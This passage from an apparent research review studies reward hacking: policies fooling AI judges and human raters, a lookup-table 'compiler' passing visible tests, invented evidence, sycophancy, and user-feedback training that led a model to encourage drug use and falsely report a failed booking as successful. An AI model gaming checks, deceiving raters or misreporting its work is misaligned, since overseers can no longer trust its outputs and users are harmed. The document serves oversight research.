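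Delay is a separate problem from volume. Agents may have to wait while someone reviews a risky action, and when the policy keeps changing during training, late judgements make that training less effective.

A time gap can exist when the rater and the model are equally able, or even when the rater is far more able. Christiano and colleagues' contractors spent only seconds on each comparison, though they were much cleverer than the simulated robots.

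### A model of incomplete evaluation

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, borrow a model from economics. Holmström and Milgrom showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's version, an output has $N$ separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and the evaluation covers only $K$ of them. The policy divides a limited budget of effort, $B$, among all $N$ according to these weights:

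$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the evaluation covers quality } i \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Developers value quality $i$ at $w_i$, and the evaluation rewards it at $r_i$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives the policy's behaviour, rather than aims the policy shares with the developers. Wang and Huang prove that the policy never puts more than the ideal effort into a quality that the evaluation leaves out, and usually puts in less, so the total value is lower than the same effort could have achieved.

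For example, suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but only one is covered, and it is rewarded at its true value. Each quality grows with the square root of the effort devoted to it, so the ideal is to split the effort evenly. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy puts 80% of its effort into the covered quality and loses about 5% of the achievable value. With $\lambda = 0.9$, it puts 99% into that quality and loses about 23%.

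The proof works for any budget, so it requires neither a gap nor a jump. But it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. In the example, quadrupling the budget doubles both qualities, including the unmeasured one. The policy neglects the unmeasured quality relative to the ideal, but its work does not get worse as it becomes more capable.

A second result concerns agents that use tools. Ten tools can interact in 45 pairs, and a hundred tools in 4,950. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of these pairs adds a new quality to check, and that each check has some minimum cost. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities it covers falls towards zero, so the gap widens gradually as tools are added.

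The weak point is their reply to the idea of scoring the whole result at once. They say that a single score covers only one dimension, but in their own model, a single score that weighted every quality as the developers do would cause no distortion. Distortion depends on which qualities affect the score, and a test of the finished product may register many interactions together.

These proofs take the evaluation's coverage as given. Wang and Huang then add an assumption, which they call plausible but not undeniable, that effective coverage may fall but never rises as the policy becomes more able. More able policies produce longer and more intricate work, and a fixed evaluation captures less of it, even if the policy isn't trying to confuse anyone. The assumption seems reasonable if the raters and their methods stay the same, though a more able policy might also explain its work better or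 supply a proof, making the work easier to check.

They also consider a much stronger assumption, that the policy spends some of its effort making its outputs harder to assess. They conjecture that this effort stops being wasted once ability passes some threshold, because additional honest work brings diminishing returns. Beyond the threshold there might be a range, which they call a "capability trap", where a more able policy leaves the developers worse off. They have only a partial proof. Even if they are right, the threshold is a level of ability that a policy could take ten years to reach, and passing it would change the policy's behaviour without any jump in its ability.

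### Four cases

Suppose a policy and an AI judge are equally capable, but the judge has one known blind spot. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judges that sometimes accept the bare words "Thought process:" as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. They predict which flaw a policy will exploit first by multiplying how often it already produces the pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A pattern that appears in 1% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time earns about 1.5 rewards in each training step of 256 answers. With the same acceptance rate, a pattern that appears once in 10,000 answers earns one reward about every 65 steps.

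The second figure is closer to how their starting model behaved. It produced any of 14 families of such patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and it learned to exploit the judges only after the researchers planted the patterns in its training examples. A blind spot is therefore harmless until the policy produces answers that trigger it often enough, but exploiting it doesn't require a capability gap. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Haosen Wang, 2026) found that a judge that solved about as many problems as the policy still came to accept nearly all of the policy's wrong answers.

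The developers know about this blind spot and can write a rule against it, but that removes only one error. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern in each of four training runs, the policy learned to exploit a different one.

Now suppose that the policy proves theorems far beyond any human mathematician and a computer checks every step. There is still no gap in the sense that matters, because the checker reliably rejects bad proofs however hard they were to find. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that such a checker's verdicts must track the truth, that checking must take much less effort than producing the work, and that the checker must hold up against a policy trained to get past it. The paper finds that these conditions are met together only in formal settings such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of games. Wang and Huang likewise exempt formal verification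 from their model where it covers every aspect of quality. Errors are still possible because someone has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

Whether a constant gap is safe as both sides improve depends on what stays constant. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play games in which one side tries to get past the other's oversight. They rated the players with Elo scores, as in chess, and found that extra general ability helped the two sides by different amounts. It helped the evading side more when the game was to hide a malicious flaw in a program. In debates, it helped the judge and made almost no difference to the debaters.

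Suppose that every point of general ability adds one point to evading and half a point to checking. If both players gain 400 points of general ability, the general gap between them is unchanged, but the evader has gained 200 points on the checker. An evenly matched checker would see its chance of winning fall from 50% to 24%. (In the actual program game, the abler models mostly wrote more flaws that worked, and the working ones were no harder to spot.)

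Even a constant gap on the task itself is safe only if the rater is ahead. A rater who can always judge tasks two hours longer than the policy can do will always have something useful to teach it, but a rater who is always two hours behind the policy never will.

The last case is a gap that widens slowly for years. Suppose the share of a policy's work that raters can judge properly falls from 95% to 50% over five years. A decline of nine percentage points a year gives developers plenty of time to respond, but only if they notice it. They usually measure raters' approval, which may rise throughout. They could ask experts to spend days on a small random sample of the work each year. This would reveal the decline if the raters lacked only time, and probably also if they lacked access to the evidence. It would reveal much less of the decline if even the best experts lacked the skill to judge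 the work.

### Which premises need which condition

The claims that raters make systematic errors and that training finds them require only exploitable errors and a policy that comes across them while sampling. The claim that harder tasks favour exploitation requires a capability gap on the tasks developers train on. Developers may fail to repair the problem in time because progress is fast, but also because nobody notices the problem or because better evaluation costs more than a company wants to spend.

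Some versions of the last two premises do need a jump. The forum post *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* argues that developers can currently fix problems from one generation of models to the next, but that many safeguards will break once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Cotra's route to catastrophe depends more on a gap, and Cotra expects it to work even if AI improves more slowly.

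| Premise | Rater error | Capability gap | Capability jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Raters make systematic errors | Needed: this is the premise itself | Not needed | Not needed |
| 2. Training finds those errors | Needed, along with a policy that samples outputs which exploit them | Not needed | Not needed |
| 3. Harder tasks make exploitation easier than doing the work | Needed | Needed on the tasks used in training | Not needed |
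| 4. Developers fail to notice or repair this in time | Needed, along with repair that lags | Not always needed, but makes errors harder to notice | Needed only where slower progress would have left time for a repair |
| 5. The result is catastrophic | Needed, but far from enough | Needed in Cotra's version, where people cannot follow the models' work | Needed only in versions where rapid progress defeats safeguards that would otherwise have held |

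## Tests with AI judges: how far exploitation depends on the gap

If a capability gap drives exploitation, a policy further ahead of its rater should exploit that rater sooner and more thoroughly. AI judges allow the cleanest test of this, because researchers can replace a judge of 3 billion parameters with one of 7 billion, keep everything else the same and run the training again. They can't make a human rater twice as able, or return one to the state they were in before training started. If the tasks are mathematics problems with known answers, researchers can also hide the answers from the judge and use them afterwards to measure its false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong solutions it accepts.

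The method is limited because it uses problems whose answers are already known, which don't need a judge, and because AI judges may not make the same mistakes as people.

### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

For any given policy, a better judge also has a larger gap over the policy, so changing only the judge can't show whether exploitation depends on the judge's ability or on the gap. Wang therefore tested each of two policies with several judges, so that some pairings had similar gaps but different judges.

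The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Wang trained them on the primary-school word problems in GSM8K. Before training, the smaller model could solve 33% of the problems and the larger 61%. The eight judges came from four model families and had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict on the final answer. The more strongly it leaned towards "yes", the more reward the policy earned.

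In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance rates, judges accepted more answers as training went on, but the policies didn't get better at mathematics. Under a 3B Qwen judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% in 150 steps while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Under a 1B OLMo judge, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. Average accuracy never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any pairing.

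Small models might fail to improve under any reward, so Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. The larger policy gained about 5 points, which suggests that it had failed to improve because of the judges. The smaller policy stayed at about 32%, with no clear gain, so its failure to improve under the judges is only weak evidence against them. Its steep losses under the weaker judges are stronger evidence, because rewarding correct answers caused no such losses.

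The wrong answers that the judges accepted mostly contained ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the result. Wang sampled 220 of the accepted wrong answers and found that 127 set the problem up wrongly and 54 contained an arithmetic slip. The policies had learned to write fluent wrong solutions and didn't need strange tricks to get them accepted.

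### Whether the judge or the gap sets the pace

Judges differ in how many wrong answers they accept before training, so Wang measured how far each one moved from its own starting point:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

FPR is the current false-positive rate and $\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate at the start. The 3B Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at the start and about 86% at the end, so $h$ was about 0.81, or four-fifths of the way to accepting every wrong answer. The average of $h$ late in training measures the depth of exploitation, and the step at which $h$ passes 0.5 measures the pace.

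Exploitation was usually shallower when the judge had better discrimination, meaning a higher chance of scoring a random correct answer above a random wrong one. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between depth and discrimination was −0.69. The correlation between depth and the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily have been due to chance. Judge size predicted depth poorly across families. Judges of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ended at depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

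Wang's "capability gap" is the judge's lead over the policy, which is the reverse of the definition above, where a positive gap means that the policy is ahead. It is the judge's discrimination minus the policy's accuracy, both converted to log-odds. If the gap sets the pace, a judge with a larger lead should hold out longer. Wang chose two pairs of pairings in advance to check this:

| Comparison | Policy | Judge (Qwen2.5) | Judge's lead | Steps until $h$ passes 0.5 | Depth |
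|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge facing the larger capability gap was fooled sooner and, by the end, more deeply. In the first comparison, it was fooled 3.5 times as fast. That figure is somewhat inflated because the 7B judge settled just below the halfway mark, and some runs took a long time to cross it. With a threshold of 0.3 instead, the ratio was 2.6.

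This counts against the gap explanation but does not refute it. Wang's gap is the judge's discrimination, on a log-odds scale, minus a constant for each policy. With only two policies, the two explanations make similar predictions for most of the 12 pairings, and Wang concludes that the data cannot formally separate them. The study also covers only one kind of task, policies of at most 1.5 billion parameters, and judges that gave their verdicts without reasoning first.

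It also doesn't include a clean test of a weaker judge. The only judge smaller than its policy could solve almost as many of the problems (58.5%, against 61% for the policy), and it came from a different model family. Wang compared it with a judge that ended up accepting 98% of wrong answers, so the smaller judge could hardly do worse.

### Odd answers and hard problems

A judge that scores well on ordinary answers can still fail badly on strange ones that the accuracy test didn't include. Lyu and colleagues compared a judge trained specially to check mathematics with the general model it came from. On ordinary answers, the specialist scored about 98% and the original about 93%. But the specialist accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer to 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. After the researchers planted such patterns in the policy's training examples, the policy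 exploited the specialist in all three runs on hard problems and the original in only one.

In their experiments, exploitation also depended on how hard the task was for the policy. Each of 12 matched pairs had one run on problems the policy initially solved about 17% of the time and one on problems it initially solved 76% of the time. In seven pairs, the policy exploited its judge only on the hard problems, and no pair showed the reverse.

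The training algorithm explains much of this. It takes eight attempts at a problem and measures how far each attempt's reward is from the group's average, in standard deviations. If the judge accepts six of the eight attempts, each of those scores about 0.5. If it accepts only one, that attempt scores about 2.5. On a hard problem, an accepted trick is often the only success in its group, so training reinforces it much more strongly than it would if most attempts were accepted. The policy therefore learns tricks more readily when the task is too hard for it, even if it is no more capable than the judge.

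### One model as both policy and judge

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, removed the difference between policy and judge by using one model for both. A 4B Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems several times and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed close to 20%.

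Simple arithmetic connects these figures. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $m$ the share of correct answers that the judge wrongly rejects. The judge accepts a share $1-m$ of the correct answers and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, so its overall acceptance rate is

$$p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$$

Subtracting the accuracy shows how much the judge overstates it:

$$p - a = (1-a)f - am \;\leq\; 1-a$$

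The limit holds because $f$ can't exceed 1 and $am$ can't be negative.

Before training, about 209 of every 1,000 answers were correct. The judge accepted 201 of these and 515 (65%) of the 791 wrong answers. That was 716 in total, so it overstated accuracy by 51 percentage points. After training, in one of Zhou's three runs, the judge accepted about 193 of 200 correct answers and 725 of 800 wrong ones, overstating accuracy by about 72 points out of a possible 80. The average over the three runs was 74 points.

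The limit just means that a judge can't accept more than every answer, but it helps show where exploitation can do the most damage. A judge that approves everything overstates a policy's accuracy by only 5 points if the policy is right 95% of the time, but by 80 points if it is right 20% of the time. Neither figure depends on whether the judge or the policy is more capable.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format with its reasoning mode switched off. The model can solve about 93% of these problems when free to reason, so the experiment handicaps a capable policy to imitate one working at the limit of its ability. When Zhou let the model reason on a related set of problems, its accuracy before training was 84% and the overstatement was only 9 points, though the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed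 to catch common misconceptions, the model answered truthfully 89% of the time and Zhou found no exploitation.

Making the policy and judge more capable together did little to reduce the overstatement. Zhou repeated the experiment on a sample of 128 problems with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, each judging itself. The overstatement after training was 64, 61, 62 and 53 points, respectively. It was smaller for the 14B model because that model started at 42% accuracy and so had fewer wrong answers that could be judged correct.

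### Larger judges and judges from other families

A model might fool itself because it shares its own blind spots, so Zhou showed the 4B policy's answers to other judges. The larger judges and those from other families had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
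| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the 4B, Llama and Gemma judges, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

All the judges accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after the training. Training against one judge had apparently made the errors more convincing in general. The 14B judge did better than the 4B judge both before and after training, so ability helped. But the 14B judge, at three and a half times the policy's size, still accepted about three-quarters of the policy's wrong answers. When Zhou used the three-judge panel as the reward, the policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and a 14B judge outside the panel also accepted many more.

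Zhou limited each verdict to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which kept these judges from performing at their full ability. Exploitation was also not inevitable. With a Gemma model as both policy and judge, acceptance rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring made little difference. On the 128-problem sample, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, and to accept only a match. The judge could still see the policy's answer, but the share of wrong answers it accepted fell to 1.2%.

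This works because an independent judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the identical mistake. If it solves a share $s$ of the problems that the policy gets wrong, then

$$f \leq 1 - s$$

Zhou's judge solved 93% of these problems, so it would have accepted at most 7% of the wrong answers if it had judged them independently. It accepted 71.9%, about ten times as many. Although it had been told to recompute, it was evidently relying on the answers it was shown.

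The remedy also worked during training. Zhou used a stricter version, in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and used the resulting verdicts as the reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward stopped the exploitation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat, so the policy didn't learn much mathematics.

Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning. In the Gemma experiments, the judge that solved problems for itself could reason for up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge had only 256. Matching answers also requires a task with one final answer, which excludes essays, advice and most research.

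More importantly for the gap, this remedy works only if the judge can do the task. Zhou tested this in programming by having judges choose from 16 attempts at each problem and comparing their verdicts with hidden tests. When an 8B judge committed to its own solution first, its overstatement fell from 38 points to 23. The overstatement of a 1.7B judge, which mostly wrote wrong solutions, rose from 59 to 64. The remedy therefore corrects an error in judges that are already capable enough, but stops working when a policy takes on problems its judge can't solve.

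### A small policy and much stronger judges

In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 8B policy misled gpt-oss-120b with invented rules, although it had never trained against that model. It trained against a 4B judge that had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's scores and written reasoning, and the exploits that worked on the small judge also worked on the large one.

That did not happen with the simpler judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, which the researchers trained to give a score without reasoning. Policies soon earned nearly full marks from these judges, but gpt-oss-120b rated the same outputs lower and lower. Larger judges delayed this decline and let the policies improve further first, but none prevented it. In these runs gpt-oss-120b could recognise the exploits because they relied on weaknesses that only the small judges had.

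Imitating gpt-oss-120b's reasoning seems to have made the difference. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without this imitation, the resulting policies again fooled only the judge they had trained against. The most likely explanation is that the imitating judges learned the larger model's blind spots along with its skill, so a policy could find those blind spots by training against the smaller judge.

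The policies' scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for roughly 700 to 1,000 training steps, then climbed much faster, probably because the policies had found an effective strategy. A developer watching the scores might have taken this for a sudden gain in ability. The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn about the pattern, but the judge still failed to detect it.

This is the clearest case of a weaker policy exploiting much stronger judges, but the evidence is narrow. Policies that started from two other small models scored lower on the public benchmark. The strategy also depended on text that looked like official rules or a finished assessment, which language models tend to mistake for instructions.

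### Abler coding models exploit less

In programming, greater ability can make exploitation less severe. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent could run visible tests, which mostly checked one feature at a time. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. They call the difference between the two pass rates the "reward hacking gap". It measures how much the visible score overstates the quality of the work, and is unrelated to any difference in ability between policy and rater.

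All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the more capable ones did much better on the hidden tests. Their overstatement was therefore smaller, though even the best models had some. The study measured capability by scores on MMLU, a general exam benchmark that is only a rough guide to programming skill.

The most blatant exploit was a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up each test program in a table and printed an answer the agent had computed in advance, without compiling anything. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the version with the higher visible score.

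Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, features that worked separately failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the parts that grouped and joined data didn't share information. The agent may have aimed only at the visible tests, or it may have been unable to build a system whose parts worked together. Zhao and colleagues tried adding tests of combined features to the visible set. On one database task, this cut the overstatement from 35 points to 9, as one would expect if the agent had lacked only the incentive to make features work together. On the C compiler, the overstatement rose by 25 points, which looks more like a lack of ability. So the stronger models' advantage probably comes partly from competence rather than restraint.

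The study also tested a compiler from outside these experiments, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and against a different, much larger test suite. It passed 98% of the visible tests and 83% of the hidden ones. Most of its failures came from not rejecting invalid programs, and the suite used in its development had contained only valid ones. Wang and Huang's model predicts this neglect of unmeasured qualities.

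These results fit both the earlier argument that a more capable policy has less to gain from exploiting its rater on any given task and the reply that developers then move on to harder tasks. In the worst tenth of cases, overstatement grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only a modest part of the variation.

SpecBench can't show what happens during training, because Zhao and colleagues did not train any models. Its grader was also a fixed set of tests, which may be incomplete but whose results a fluent argument can't change.

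### When the policy is far ahead

Policies in these experiments exploited judges about as capable as themselves, and sometimes judges that were much more capable. Exploitation required a judge with errors the policy could find and, in several cases, a task that was hard for the policy to do honestly. There is less evidence about policies that are much more capable than their judges.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, using the same judge for all three. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, checked answers against a list of criteria. At regular intervals, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit were rejected by all three of a set of stronger models. For each policy, this share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage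 points. When they trained the 7B policy with a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

So a policy more than four times as large was no worse, while a better judge made a big difference. But the largest policy was probably not far ahead of GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers ran each setting only once.

Even the better judge could not make up for bad lists of criteria, because a judge can apply such a list without mistakes and still reward worse answers. When the three stronger models followed the lists, they rated the policy trained against gpt-oss-120b higher than the untrained one on 86% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the lists, they rated the untrained policy higher on 78%. About 90% of the weight in the lists was for things an answer should contain, and the trained policy wrote long answers with more false claims.

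*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing a policy more capable than its judge. The policy started slightly below its judge and overtook it during training. With an even weaker judge, exploitation set in faster, but weakening a judge both makes it worse at telling good answers from bad and widens the capability gap, so the result leaves open which of the two was responsible.

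The two explanations may not be fully separate, because a judge's discrimination depends on whose answers it judges. Wang paired four judges with both policies, and all four were worse at telling right from wrong in the larger policy's answers. The smallest judge's discrimination was 0.74 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.68 on the larger's. The larger policy did not go on to fool these judges more deeply, so over a threefold difference in size the effect was too small to matter. But a much more capable policy might turn a good judge into a poor one without any change in the judge, and none of these experiments gave the policy a large enough lead to test this.

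## Evidence from human raters and users

There is less direct evidence about human raters than about AI judges, because testing people is slow and expensive. Researchers have mostly trained policies against a stand-in for human raters or examined choices that real raters had already made.

### Timed raters before and after RLHF

In the best-known experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two models of about 7 billion parameters (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). One answered questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark, by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark. QuALITY includes correct answers and APPS includes tests, so the researchers knew which outputs raters should have accepted.

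The reading task had 35 paid raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. The programming task had 10, all engineering and computer science students with Python experience. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. They earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

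The researchers did not train the models on these people's verdicts. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one trained on earlier human verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the benchmark's two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that raters relied on two or three simple tests.

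| Task | Reward used in training | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model fitted to verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading | Model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

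The paper's abstract reports that false positives rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, both in percentage points. In relative terms, raters became about 60% more likely to accept a wrong output, while the models barely improved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, gives a change in correctness of −1.8 for the run with Chatbot Arena votes.

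More generous grading, less effort or a few gullible raters don't explain why errors rose after RLHF. If raters had simply become more generous, they would have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. On the reading task, where about half the answers were right, these changes would have roughly cancelled out and left the error rate about the same. Raters judging programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of raters made more errors after RLHF.

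Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, which they gave only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Those models got better at the tasks, and false positives rose much less than with the other rewards. Flaws in the other rewards therefore probably caused most of the rise in false positives seen with them.

The raters' comments suggest how the models did it. The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were consistent and the invented evidence sounded authoritative. The programming model began to write tangled code with fewer separate functions. In one case, the original model's program passed 58% of the benchmark's tests, but its clear structure let a rater see that it had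 missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 33%. The rater couldn't follow it, so they wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed all three.

The raters clearly made systematic errors. They had only three minutes to read a typical passage of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which is too little time to read it properly. But the policy wasn't more skilled than they were. It chose the right answer out of two only about half the time, which is no better than guessing. Its ability also hardly changed, so there was no capability jump. It had learned to argue better for its answers, which were wrong as often as before.

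### What the models in that experiment could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training setup may account for much of the result. They accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong that incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

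Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the reading task. The reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument but never the passage, so it could judge an argument only by whether it sounded right. The policy saw only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. They used GPT-4o to compare the shortened passages with the full ones and found that about 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to identify the correct answer. When they repeated the original training, the reward rose and accuracy slipped, as in the original paper, but the policy was choosing the same letter about 98% of the time.

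They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1 8B because Llama 2 could not take in such long texts. They also changed the prompts to make the policy reason before answering and to tell the reward model to distrust any quotation without a mark confirming that it came from the passage. Accuracy now rose to about 70% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared.

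The original result depended on the older model or the older prompts as well as on the missing text, so it may be fragile. The test for reward hacking was whether accuracy fell as the reward rose. With the passages shortened again but the newer model and prompts kept, accuracy stayed close to guessing but did not fall. The policy may still have become better at misleading human raters, because a policy can become more convincing while its accuracy stays flat, and nobody showed them this policy's arguments.

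Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings, the reading task with Chatbot Arena votes, and did no new human study. For programming, they mainly inspected the code and data. That code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens, which could itself have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect on programming.

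The original researchers reply that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters in a hurry can't check a long article for every answer. They add that training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that they never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, although their paper didn't mention the missing passage, and even a hurried rater can look something up. It works less well for the policy, because cutting the policy's text makes honest success nearly impossible rather than imitating a weakness in a rater. Persuasion is then the main way to earn more reward. Zhou's experiment did something similar by stopping a capable model from reasoning about mathematics problems.

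The human measurements still hold despite the criticism, because raters did accept more wrong outputs from the trained models, whatever had gone wrong in training. The models had never trained against those raters, so tricks learned from a flawed reward can evidently fool people too. But the reading task is poor evidence about policies that could have done the work without such tricks. The programming result is probably a better guide, since the policy received about two-thirds of the problems intact.

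### Paid raters and agreeable answers

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested whether raters reward sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and imagined a user stating each one and asking for comments. A model wrote answers that agreed with the user, and the researchers used a reward model to pick the most convincing of 4,096 attempts.

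Five crowd-workers judged each pair, choosing between one of these agreeable answers and one that corrected the user and explained the mistake. The workers weren't allowed to look anything up, and they did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable answers weren't flattering them. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions, meaning those that Anthropic's model Claude 2 rated as more likely to be true.

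The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 showed a similar weakness. It was trained on human choices for helpfulness and AI judgements for harmlessness. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored them lower 45% of the time.

Sharma and colleagues also had this reward model pick the best of 4,096 answers from a model they had told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of its picks were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a perfect judge choosing from the same number of answers. So for about half of these misconceptions, a truthful answer was probably available but the reward model did not pick it.

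These results show that raters and reward models make exploitable errors. They are weaker evidence that training teaches models to exploit those errors, because the researchers had told a model to agree convincingly. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. When the researchers used the same reward model to select answers from a model they hadn't told to agree, two of the three forms they measured became less common. The experiment involved a capability gap, since the crowd-workers lacked expert knowledge and any means of checking, but it did not involve a capability jump.

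If people usually preferred agreement, their choices should show it even when nobody has written answers to fool them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, looked for this preference in three public datasets of people's choices between answers. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowd-workers judged answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains choices by real users, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries. An AI grader, whose labels matched human ones about 92% of the time in tests, assessed how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

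The overall preference for agreeable answers was weak. People chose the more agreeable answer over the less agreeable one by a margin of 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Most often, the two answers were equally agreeable. Some of this preference was deserved, because a good answer should agree with a correct claim. When users made correct factual claims, the margin was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena.

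The averages combine users and paid workers, whose preferences differed widely. When users made mistaken claims about morality or their dealings with other people, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured agreement by 23.4 points. The crowd-workers favoured it by only 3.4 points, and the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred disagreement. People may find it harder to reward corrections of their own mistakes. But the three collections also differ in their requests, instructions and models, so the comparison can't show whether this caused the difference.

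### Training on users' approval

A policy usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its output, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a user's messages reveal a lot about the user, so a policy trained on user feedback can learn tricks that work on particular kinds of users. This weakens the protection that Cotra saw in mixing raters with different biases.

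Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. They mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In a therapy setting, where the simulated users wanted support for drug use or violence, the model learned to encourage that behavior. In a booking setting, the tool failed in a way the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim the booking had succeeded.

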